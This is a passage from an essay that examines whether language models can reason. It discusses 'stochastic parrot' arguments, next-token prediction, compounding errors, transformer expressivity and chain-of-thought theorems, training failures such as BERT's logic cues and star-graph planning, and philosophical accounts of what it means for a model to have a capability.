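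Human judgement may also involve random sampling. Some psychologists think people often judge by bringing to mind a few possibilities, more or less at random, instead of weighing all of them. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked the same people to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, as we would expect if each guess were partly a new random sample. This doesn't show that human judgement in general works by sampling, but if it did work that way, I doubt anyone would conclude that people had never reasoned.

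An operator can run the same weights without random sampling by always choosing the most probable token. Aboulalaâ reports that users can no longer change such settings on several leading models, but anyone can do so on a model with public weights. If random sampling were what prevented reasoning, changing this setting could enable a model to reason without changing what it had learned, and I don't know of a critic who accepts that conclusion.

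### What "stochastic" refers to

Floridi and colleagues respond to the point about temperature that generation remains stochastic even if the model always takes the top token, because training started from random weights and produced a model that encodes frequencies and correlations. But this changes what "stochastic" refers to, from how tokens are sampled to how the model was trained, and then to the frequencies and correlations it learned.

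They also observe, rightly, that whether a process is stochastic can depend on how we describe it. If a man wears a suit on exactly the mornings when his coin lands heads, his clothes look random to his colleagues, but anyone who sees the coin can predict them. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, called a seed. Someone who knew the seed could in principle predict every token a model will draw at any temperature. It would be odd if a model's ability to reason depended on whether someone had written down the seed.

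At least four claims go under the same word, and each is also true of something that can follow logic:

| What "stochastic" can mean | In a language model | The same in another case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling | The program draws the next token | A primality test draws its bases |
| Chance in training | Initial weights and the order of texts are random | A student happens to get some exercises and not others |
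| Learning from statistics | Training fits the weights to patterns in text | A scientist weighs hypotheses against data |
| Probabilistic description | An observer can predict outputs only as probabilities | An observer who can't see a theorem prover's input can only guess its output |

Learning from statistics looks the most damaging of these, but the description is broad. *The New Associationism* (2026) remarks that many approaches to learning are statistical in some sense. These include rationalist theories, since the learner they describe also evaluates hypotheses against evidence. The argument that a language model cannot reason therefore needs a further premise, that the model learned only correlations between words.

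### Stochastic parrots and learning from form

People often use "stochastic parrot" as shorthand for the argument from chance. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, introduced the phrase for a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. In May 2026, Bender wrote that the phrase is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. It is therefore unfair to treat the paper as a failed proof that models can't reason. One may still ask whether the description fits a given system.

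Salvaggio (2026) reads the original passage closely and sympathetically but finds some weak points. The passage says that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", but Salvaggio responds that much of the internet consists of people doing exactly that. He still thinks the deeper point survives, because the data contain the form of such sharing but not the intention behind it. He is more doubtful of the claim that the generated text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since companies work hard to tailor the output to an imagined reader.

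Bender has a different argument, which doesn't depend on random sampling. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what someone intends to communicate with it. These intentions are about things outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because it never receives the intentions.

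Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. But when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help building a weapon, the octopus can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

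Bender and Koller's argument does not depend on randomness. It would apply equally to an octopus that always sent the single most likely reply. Their conclusion is also about meaning, and a conclusion about reasoning needs a further step. The inference about Ned and the glims was valid without relying on meaning. But helping A takes both reasoning and a grasp of what sticks and bears are, so a system without meaning would at least be unable to reason its way to much practical advice.

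The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict strings, which is how Bender and Koller define a language model. In another of their thought experiments, a model trains on Java programs alone, without sample inputs and outputs, and so gets no information about what the programs do. Reasoning models do get such information when their training rewards code that passes tests. It is debatable whether this feedback is enough for meaning, but such a model has learned from more than form.

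### "It only predicts the next token"

A popular variant of the argument replaces chance with the claim that a language model merely predicts the next token. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper objects that next-token prediction is only one stage of training and that models fresh from this stage are nothing like today's products. Researchers disagree about how much the later stages change. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that some consider models trained by reinforcement learning necessarily more than next-token predictors, while others question how far this training differs from ordinary optimisation. The disagreement is partly about what "next-token predictor" means, since reinforcement learning changes the training objective but the model still writes one token at a time.

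Grzankowski and colleagues ask why anyone who reduces a model to its basic operations should stop at tokens. By the same logic, the model would be "just a number cruncher", since all it does is multiply and add. People don't say this, because developers selected the arithmetic for how well it predicts tokens. The Play-Doh argument then moves the description up one more level, above token prediction.

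Grzankowski and colleagues support this with a comparison from biology. On the gene's-eye view, natural selection is fundamentally about which genes get copied, and organisms matter only as vehicles. Critics reply that genes work only within an integrated genome and a developing body, so looking at genes alone misses structure that affects which of them survive. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the token-by-token procedure similarly explains how a model assembles a paragraph but not what it has learned about how sentences and paragraphs fit together.

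I find this persuasive as a point about explanation but weak as evidence of reasoning, since a network could learn a lot about how paragraphs are organised and still be bad at logic. Their discussion of functions includes a more useful example, the spray WD-40. Its makers designed it to displace water and never reworked it for other purposes, so the authors insist that it is "just a water displacer", no matter how many people use it on hinges. Yet they also say that it is good at lubricating. So a language model might be able to reason even if it were just a next-token predictor in this sense.

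Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the "just a predictor" view confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution optimised people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about survival or reproduction. Predictive coding offers a closer parallel to language models. On this theory, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself, so a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The child's thinking doesn't have to be about prediction, and Alexander thinks an AI's doesn't either.

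Alexander admits that the comparisons are inexact. Evolution corresponds more closely to the companies that design the models than to next-token prediction. He calls the comparison with predictive coding "very close (not exact)", but predictive coding explains only some of how people learn, and sensory input differs from text in ways he sets aside. The comparisons do establish that a training objective doesn't dictate the form of what a system learns. Alexander goes further and writes that an AI probably contains a model of the world, as a person does. He may be right, but the comparisons can't show it, because prediction can also produce shallow tricks.

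Shanahan, whose earlier paper both sides quote, has since withdrawn some of the wording that encouraged the reductive view. He had written that many tasks that demand intelligence in people can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. He now says "cast as" would have been better, because he hadn't meant to rule out calling the models intelligent.

### Whether models learn only surface patterns

The best way to repair the argument is to remove its appeal to chance. The repaired argument is that training on text gives a model only surface patterns, meaning regularities in which words go together, and that such patterns aren't sensitive to logical relations. If both claims are true, then on the process account the model doesn't reason at any sampling temperature.

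This criticism has some merit. Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in the pretraining objective refers to the world or to truth. A false sentence that sounds right can be highly probable, and a probability of 0.7 for a token is an estimate of how often it comes next, not a degree of belief that the sentence is true. Some models have demonstrably relied on surface cues. Bender and Koller cite Niven and Kao's study of BERT, a 2018 language model that did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When the researchers altered the items so that particular words no longer revealed the answers, its performance fell to chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer a more theoretical version of the criticism, with a planning task that a network can fail to learn from next-token training even when it sees many examples. They attribute the failure to this way of training, not to the network's design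 or the random sampling of its output.

But this evidence only shows what certain networks learned under certain conditions. Training on text doesn't imply that a system will learn only surface patterns, because the most efficient way to predict some texts is to work out the answer. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, several hundred times the number of tokens in the training text of Llama 3.1. No model can have seen more than a small fraction of the corresponding sums, and a network that has learned to add will predict the rest far better than one that has memorised examples. We have to examine a given network to find out whether it has learned to add.

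The lack of a term for truth in the training objective is also less damaging than it sounds. Aboulalaâ cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data must make up facts at a rate roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. But that result is about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts, whereas a logical consequence is determined by its premises. Reinforcement learning on problems with answers that developers can check also adds a term to the objective that depends on correctness, at least for those problems.

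*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that the two are ends of a single spectrum, and that the training data determine where a model falls on it. When each next token depends on only a small part of the preceding text, as in a worked solution where every line uses just the line or two before it, models learn to proceed step by step. Otherwise, their behaviour looks more like pattern recognition. If this is even roughly right, a model could rely only on surface patterns for one kind of problem but not for another.

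The same standard should also apply to people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* argues that many failures that critics cite as proof that models don't really reason have close counterparts in human behaviour. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, objects that they compare humans who have a body, a society and its institutions with a machine reduced to its text generator, so much of the gap they find comes from how they set up the comparison. Both points show that an error or a missing resource counts against a model only if it would also count against a person, though neither shows that models reason.

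### The reverse error

The failure of the argument from chance removes one reason to think that models can't reason, but it doesn't show that they can. Everything that defeats the argument is equally true of the old table of word pairs, which can't reason. Some people still conclude from the argument's failure that models do reason, which is a mistake of the same sort.

Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, describes another route to the same mistake. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that models that produce it are intelligent. Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, says the group chose the parrot to give this error a name. Block's machine illustrates why the inference is an error, since it would be as fluent as a person without being intelligent.

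Kempt and Lavie argue that reasoning models are no longer stochastic parrots, because they gain information from their own output, correct themselves and solve problems that used to require people. They conclude that simulated reasoning is a form of reasoning. This is a fair conclusion on the functional account, provided that the models are reliable on new problems. But it doesn't follow on the process account, because a system could write out steps that resemble reasoning and get its answers in some other way.

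## What token-by-token generation can do in principle, and what training delivers

A process that samples at random can follow logic, but each draw has some chance of a mistake, and a long argument needs many draws. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this flaw is fatal. He told a seminar at New York University that autoregressive language models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

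### Compounding errors

LeCun supposes that each new token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that the text never gets back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The same formula applies to the steps of an argument. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. LeCun grants that training can make *e* smaller, but he holds that only a different design could remove the problem.

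The algebra of the error-compounding argument is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, asks whether real systems fit the argument's assumptions that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them.

Whether errors are independent greatly affects how often a long argument succeeds. Suppose a model misreads one problem in a hundred and gets every step of that problem wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others. Its average error rate is also 1% per step, yet it completes 99% of its 1,000-step arguments correctly. Real models presumably fall somewhere between this case and LeCun's. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The risk of error also varies from token to token, because earlier tokens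 nearly determine many of the later ones. If a 1,000-token answer contains only 20 real decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer is correct with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

The assumption that nothing repairs an error matters just as much. Suppose that a model, or a program that checks its work, catches and corrects some share of the mistakes:

| Share of errors corrected | Errors left per step | Chance that all 1,000 steps end up right |
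|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 0.00004 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 0.007 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 |

Models sometimes correct themselves. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter points out that a model can write a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. The commenter takes this to refute LeCun's argument, but that conclusion is too strong, because models may make new mistakes faster than they correct old ones.

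One could defend the formula by counting only errors that a text never recovers from. But then *e* is no longer the rate of mistakes a reader sees in a model's output, so a visible error rate of 1% doesn't imply that long answers fail.

LeCun is right that a fixed rate of uncorrected errors eventually ruins any long enough task. Even with 99% of errors corrected, the probability that a million steps all succeed would be less than 1 in 10⁴³. For tasks of that size, a larger share of errors has to be corrected as the task gets longer.

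### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without an error. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests, the best models usually wrote out a full solution for up to five or six disks and almost never for more.

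Meyerson and colleagues split the twenty-disk puzzle into single moves. Each call to the language model included only the information needed for one move, so the text never grew long enough to degrade the model's output. The system sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by *k* votes. It also discarded responses with signs of trouble, such as a faulty format, because badly formatted responses are more likely to contain a wrong move.

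If the model gives the right move with probability *p* and a single wrong alternative with probability 1 − *p*, the right move wins the vote with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. Applied to the twenty-disk puzzle, the formula gives these figures:

| Required lead (*k*) | Wrong decisions per step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
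|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 |

Reaching a lead of four votes takes only slightly more than four samples per move on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a hundred times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. The system completed all the moves without a mistake, using relatively small models with no special training for reasoning.

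Voting needs random sampling. If the model always took the most probable token, repeated calls with the same prompt would return the same move, so voting could not correct a wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues compare voting with the error correction in ordinary computers and communication networks, which constantly lose and flip individual bits without the user noticing.

Voting fails if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. When the right move has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong move has 0.6, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of choosing correctly to about 0.16. The designers also have to know in advance what counts as a step. That is easy for the Towers of Hanoi, which a short conventional program can solve, as the paper acknowledges. It is much harder for a mathematician's problem, where finding the steps is most of the work. So the experiment shows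 that a system built on sampling can execute a very long procedure, but it doesn't show that the system could have devised one.

### What one pass can compute

Even a process that never makes an error could be too weak to solve some problems. Expressivity results concern what a type of network could compute if someone chose its weights freely.

Writing one token at a time does not by itself limit what texts a system can produce. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so for any way of producing text, including a logician's, some next-token predictor produces the same texts with the same probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. The defence works only if the predictor has enough computing power. If someone asks whether a 400-digit number is prime and the answer has to begin with "Yes" or "No", the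 network can make the right word probable only by testing the number before it writes anything.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers (126 in Llama 3.1 405B), and each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time. A longer input therefore increases the amount of parallel computation but not the number of sequential steps.

The task is to work out the final order of five cups in a row after a list of 1,000 instructions such as "swap the first cup with the third". A person would follow the instructions one by one, which takes 1,000 stages. A faster method combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, giving 500 combined moves, then 250, and so on, until one move is left after ten rounds. But a list of a million instructions takes twenty rounds, and the number of rounds keeps growing with the length of the list while the number of layers in the model stays the same.

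Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits may use gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the method of pairing up instructions. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The cup problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, in the sense that if it were in TC⁰, the two classes would be the same.

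In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a fixed-depth transformer computes in one pass. They assumed that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no such transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length.

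This limit describes what happens as the list of swaps gets longer. For any particular length, a transformer with enough layers could handle the list, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a given commercial model will fail on 50 swaps.

### What written steps add

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each pass then only has to read the latest order and apply one swap. The text serves as working memory, and the number of stages grows with the number of tokens.

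Three groups proved versions of this idea at around the same time. Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They showed that a transformer of fixed depth that gives the answers directly must grow in size faster than any power of the problem's length, provided that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. A transformer of constant size is enough if it writes out the steps in ordinary mathematical notation.

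Li and colleagues gave a more general construction in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A small transformer can reproduce any circuit with *T* gates in about *T* tokens by writing the value of one gate at a time. To find each value, it looks up the gate's inputs, which are already in the text, and applies a single logical operation.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can do. A number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little. If the number is proportional to the input length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the rearranging of five cups, which have 120 possible orders. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, a transformer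 with small changes to the standard design can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input length.

Other theorems go further and show that transformers are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation. *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) proves a well-known version, for a transformer that can run for any number of steps and store numbers with unlimited precision. A real model stores each number in a few bits and reads a limited stretch of text, so it has only finitely many possible states. A laptop also has finitely many states, but computer scientists still treat it as a universal machine that might run out of memory.

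Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini came closer to a real system in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They expressed a universal computer as 2,027 simple rules for rewriting a string of symbols. With one fixed prompt and no random sampling, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The construction also needs a string of unlimited length, which a simple extension of the usual generation loop provides by feeding the model one piece of the string at a time.

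That experiment used trained weights, but it does little to settle whether the system reasons, because a clerk following the 2,027 rules could do the same job without understanding any of the programs. The system can solve a problem this way only if someone provides the program.

Most of these constructions assume that the model always writes the right token. Random sampling adds little difficulty, because a designer who can choose the weights can multiply all the scores by a large number. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and it can bring the probability of the right token as close to 1 as desired.

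### Which limits rest on conjectures

Li and colleagues proved a limit on what some transformers can compute in a single pass. If a transformer has fixed depth and a fixed number of bits for each internal number, it is weaker than TC⁰ circuits, because it can't determine which symbol is in the majority. Together with a theorem from the 1980s, this result implies that it can't compute parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

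*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for more realistic models. The task is to apply several functions in sequence, such as looking up a person's employer, then the employer's city, then the city's mayor. For any fixed *L*, a text-generating transformer with *L* layers can compose *L* functions only if the list of numbers it uses for each token grows in length as a power of the input length. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier, and a chain of thought can have a similar effect.

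| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| With fixed depth and fixed precision, one pass can't compute parity | Proved |
| *L* layers can't compose *L* functions in one pass without growing much wider | Proved |
| With fixed depth and logarithmic precision, one pass can't solve the cup problem for every length | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a conjecture |
| Chains of thought of reasonable length solve exactly the problems in P | Proved for an idealised transformer |
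| Chains of thought of reasonable length can't solve every logic puzzle of the type called 3-SAT | P ≠ NP, a conjecture |

None of these claims relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that every method for solving all 3-SAT puzzles with *n* variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant *c* greater than zero. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means determining whether the variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables.

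The refutation does affect two related results. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) showed that the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another needs time proportional to the square of the text's length, unless a stronger version of the hypothesis is false. That version is false, so the paper's argument no longer rules out a faster method. There may still be no faster method, because a consequence of a false hypothesis can be true, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) stresses.

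The other result is about how long a chain of thought has to be. An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer's chain of thought in time that grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hardest 3-SAT puzzles would therefore have needed exponentially long chains. The new algorithm removes this argument, although its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

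TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ was still unproved in August 2026. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of algebraic problems and resembles P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. TC⁰ and NC¹ are traditional classes.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

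An expressivity theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training adjusts a model's weights in small steps and may never reach the suitable ones.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using simple logic problems made up of facts, rules and a question. For example, a problem might state that Alice is kind and tidy, that if she is kind and tidy she is calm, and that if she is calm she is brave, then ask whether she is brave. Answering this takes two steps of deduction, and the problems in the study needed from zero to six.

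The network was BERT, the 2018 model that had relied on surface cues in the test of understanding arguments. It read the whole problem and answered true or false, since BERT doesn't generate text token by token. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT could do the task by describing weights that make each layer carry out one round of deduction. With such weights, the standard 12-layer BERT could solve every problem in the study, and even problems that need ten steps.

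They then trained BERT on examples from one of two programs. One drew facts and rules at random and computed what followed from them. The other first set at random which statements would be true, then drew facts and rules that fitted. Both produced valid logic problems with correct answers, so a network that had learned to deduce should have solved either kind.

BERT was right more than 95% of the time at every depth on new problems from the program that had supplied its training examples, but it did far worse on problems from the other program. After training on problems where the truth values came first, it solved only about 53% of the other program's two-step problems, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training on the other kind transferred better for short deductions, but accuracy on six-step problems still fell to about 57%.

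BERT had evidently learned statistical cues, such as the number of rules in a problem. An extra rule can add conclusions but never takes any away, so the answer to a question is more likely to be "true" when there are many rules. This correlation comes from logic itself, not from a fault in the data. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the examples to remove it, which helped somewhat, but many other cues remained, and they argue that removing all of them together is infeasible.

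BERT is tiny by current standards and wrote no intermediate steps, so the experiment is poor evidence about today's models. But it does show that a network can have the capacity for correct deduction, score almost perfectly on new problems of a familiar kind, and still not have learned to deduce.

### A path that training fails to find

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a similar gap in networks that do generate text token by token. They distinguish slips during generation, which LeCun's argument is about, from a failure to learn good next-token probabilities in training. Their planning task produces the second kind of failure.

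Their task uses a star-shaped map, in which several paths lead outwards from a central node and each node has a number. The network receives all the links in random order, along with the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one path), and has to write out the path from start to goal. If the paths are 7 → 42 → 13 → 88 and 7 → 5 → 61 → 30, and the goal is 30, the right answer is 7, 5, 61, 30.

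The only hard choice is the first step away from the centre. One can find it by working backwards from the goal, since only one link leads into 30, only one into 61, and so on. After that, the network only has to follow the single link leading outwards from each node.

Training always shows the network the correct text so far, so the network can predict 61 by finding the link that starts with the preceding 5, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The network quickly learns this trick for all the later nodes. Only the first step still requires working backwards, and by then predicting the later nodes no longer trains the network to do that.

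Learning the first step from its own errors is very hard, because the network has to put together a chain of operations and gets almost no signal until all of them are right. With ten candidate operations at each of five stages, there would be 100,000 combinations to search.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, a small one from scratch and the pretrained GPT-2 Large, along with Mamba, which has a different design. They trained each network on 200,000 example maps until it fitted them perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the networks found the right path about as often as random guessing would, for instance half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five.

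Further tests supported the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the networks were trained to write the path backwards from the goal, they performed much better, and even those trained from scratch could learn the task. The researchers also hid the correct path during training so that the networks couldn't use the trick. Most networks then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier maps, networks learned to solve new examples.

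So the networks were capable of finding the path, but the usual training in the usual order didn't teach them to do it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. An author may need to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that it later resolves, but a network that is given both the conflict and the backstory can learn to write the resolution without learning to plan. They say this would be difficult to test.

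As they point out, no added program can extract a plan the network never learned, but a program can still get the right answer in this task. If the network picks one of five paths at random and follows it correctly, a checker can reject every path that misses the goal, and ten attempts include a correct one about 89% of the time. A person who looks for a factor of 391 by guessing and checking uses the same method. It becomes hopeless with many choices in a row, since ten successive choices among five options give nearly ten million combinations.

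### Making the steps learnable

Later work suggests that the failure depends on details of the training. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) attributes it to too much help during training and describes several modifications that let text-generating transformers learn the star-shaped maps. Frydenlund also finds that the task is hard partly because it is so minimal that it can't be broken into smaller tasks for the network to learn first.

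Writing out the steps can divide a problem into those smaller tasks. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic, equations and similar problems. The networks did not learn to give the answers directly, but with enough worked examples they learned to produce correct solutions step by step.

Kim and Suzuki proved a result of this sort for parity in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025). In their version, the network must also learn which input bits determine the answer. This makes gradual training very hard, because a guess that includes all but one of the right bits predicts the answer no better than chance. They showed that training on answers alone requires very many adjustments to the weights. But if the examples also show the parities of smaller groups of bits, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single adjustment.

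Ordinary text rarely includes every step, though, and most people who state an answer online show no working. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this situation in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), again with parity. Most of their training examples gave only the answer, and a few included the full working. A network trained only to predict this text usually imitated the short examples and guessed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, which came disproportionately from attempts that included the working, so the network wrote out the steps more often and its accuracy rose.

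This is one explanation of why reinforcement learning lengthens chains of thought and makes correct answers more frequent. Without random sampling, the network would never use the longer method. The proof is for a much simpler kind of network than a transformer, but Tsilivis and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained Llama models on school mathematics. The proof also assumes that worked examples are not vanishingly rare in the original data, because reinforcement learning can only reward a method that the network sometimes uses.

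## What it means for a particular system to have a capability

Suppose a language model solves a certain mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts. Two people who agree on that record may still disagree about whether the model can solve the problem, because one thinks a single success is enough and the other thinks "can" requires succeeding more often.

Philosophers have long argued about what it means for a person to have a capability. On a traditional view, the conditional analysis, a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this view to language models.

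### Succeeding when trying

Their running example is Kevin, who supposedly can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may just be lucky, so an ability requires reliable success. But reliable success isn't enough, because he could judge every vase correctly without detecting forgeries. He may have seen all these vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be separating damaged vases from intact ones in a collection where the damaged ones happen to be the forgeries.

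A model can also be right by coincidence. If a user tells a chatbot to answer "57" to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the chatbot gives the correct sum without doing the addition.

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across many questions when that output is best explained as directed at the task. The background conditions include the prompt, the temperature and the sampling method. They say for short that the model "tries" when its output is directed at a task in this sense, but they leave open whether a model literally tries to do anything.

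Their test for trying changes the input in two ways. A change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, should change the output. A change that doesn't matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34", should leave it the same. The chatbot that answers "57" to everything fails the first part. A chatbot instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may also say "57" by chance, but it fails the second part because its answer is likely to change when the wording does.

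On this account, a failure counts against a model only if the model was trying. Developers train models to refuse requests for hate speech, for instance, but a refusal doesn't show that a model is unable to write it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, not how well it does when it does try. They also say that worked examples in a prompt help by making the model more likely to attempt the intended task, whereas a chain of thought helps by making an attempt more likely to succeed.

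### Objections to the conditional analysis

The best-known objection, from the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm, is that someone may be unable to try. Harding and Sharadin imagine safety training so effective that no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They say they could repair the analysis by also requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model. For a model that writes text, they measure availability by the probability that it produces text that counts as the action, which makes ability a matter of degree.

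A second objection concerns luck. *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* describes two people who could each do something that would save some trapped miners, though neither is in a position to choose to save them. The conditional analysis implies that if only one of them would happen to do the right thing when they tried, only that person can save the miners. The post rejects this conclusion and argues that requiring a high success rate doesn't avoid the problem.

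Models can have lucky habits of this kind. At temperature zero, a model that has learned nothing about a multiple-choice question may still pick C every time, and if C is right, it will always answer that question correctly. Harding and Sharadin require success across many questions, which exposes most such habits, though a habit could still happen to give the right answers on a whole test.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that changing the input also can't distinguish two processes that would give the same outputs in all conditions. During the hour of conversation it is built to handle, Block's machine would pass their test for trying to hold a conversation, and it would succeed in holding one. So their behavioural test suits the functional account of reasoning better than the process account. They add that finding the best explanation of an output may require researchers to examine and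 intervene on the model's internal states.

Their rule about trying could also excuse too many failures to answer. If a model tries only three questions out of a hundred and gets those three right, the analysis discards the other 97. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claiming an ability in such cases. I would also report how often the model tried, along with how often it succeeded, because a user gains little from an ability the model seldom uses.

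### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, which is fairly stable. Performance is what she says on a given occasion, which also depends on the circumstances. Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers neglect this distinction when they compare people with machines. A machine may fail because it lacks the knowledge or because superficial constraints keep it from showing what it knows. Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which put similar constraints on people and machines.

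Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, so that the terms can apply to a model without assuming that it knows anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can have either without the other, since a student who cheats succeeds without competence and a well-prepared student may fail out of nervousness.

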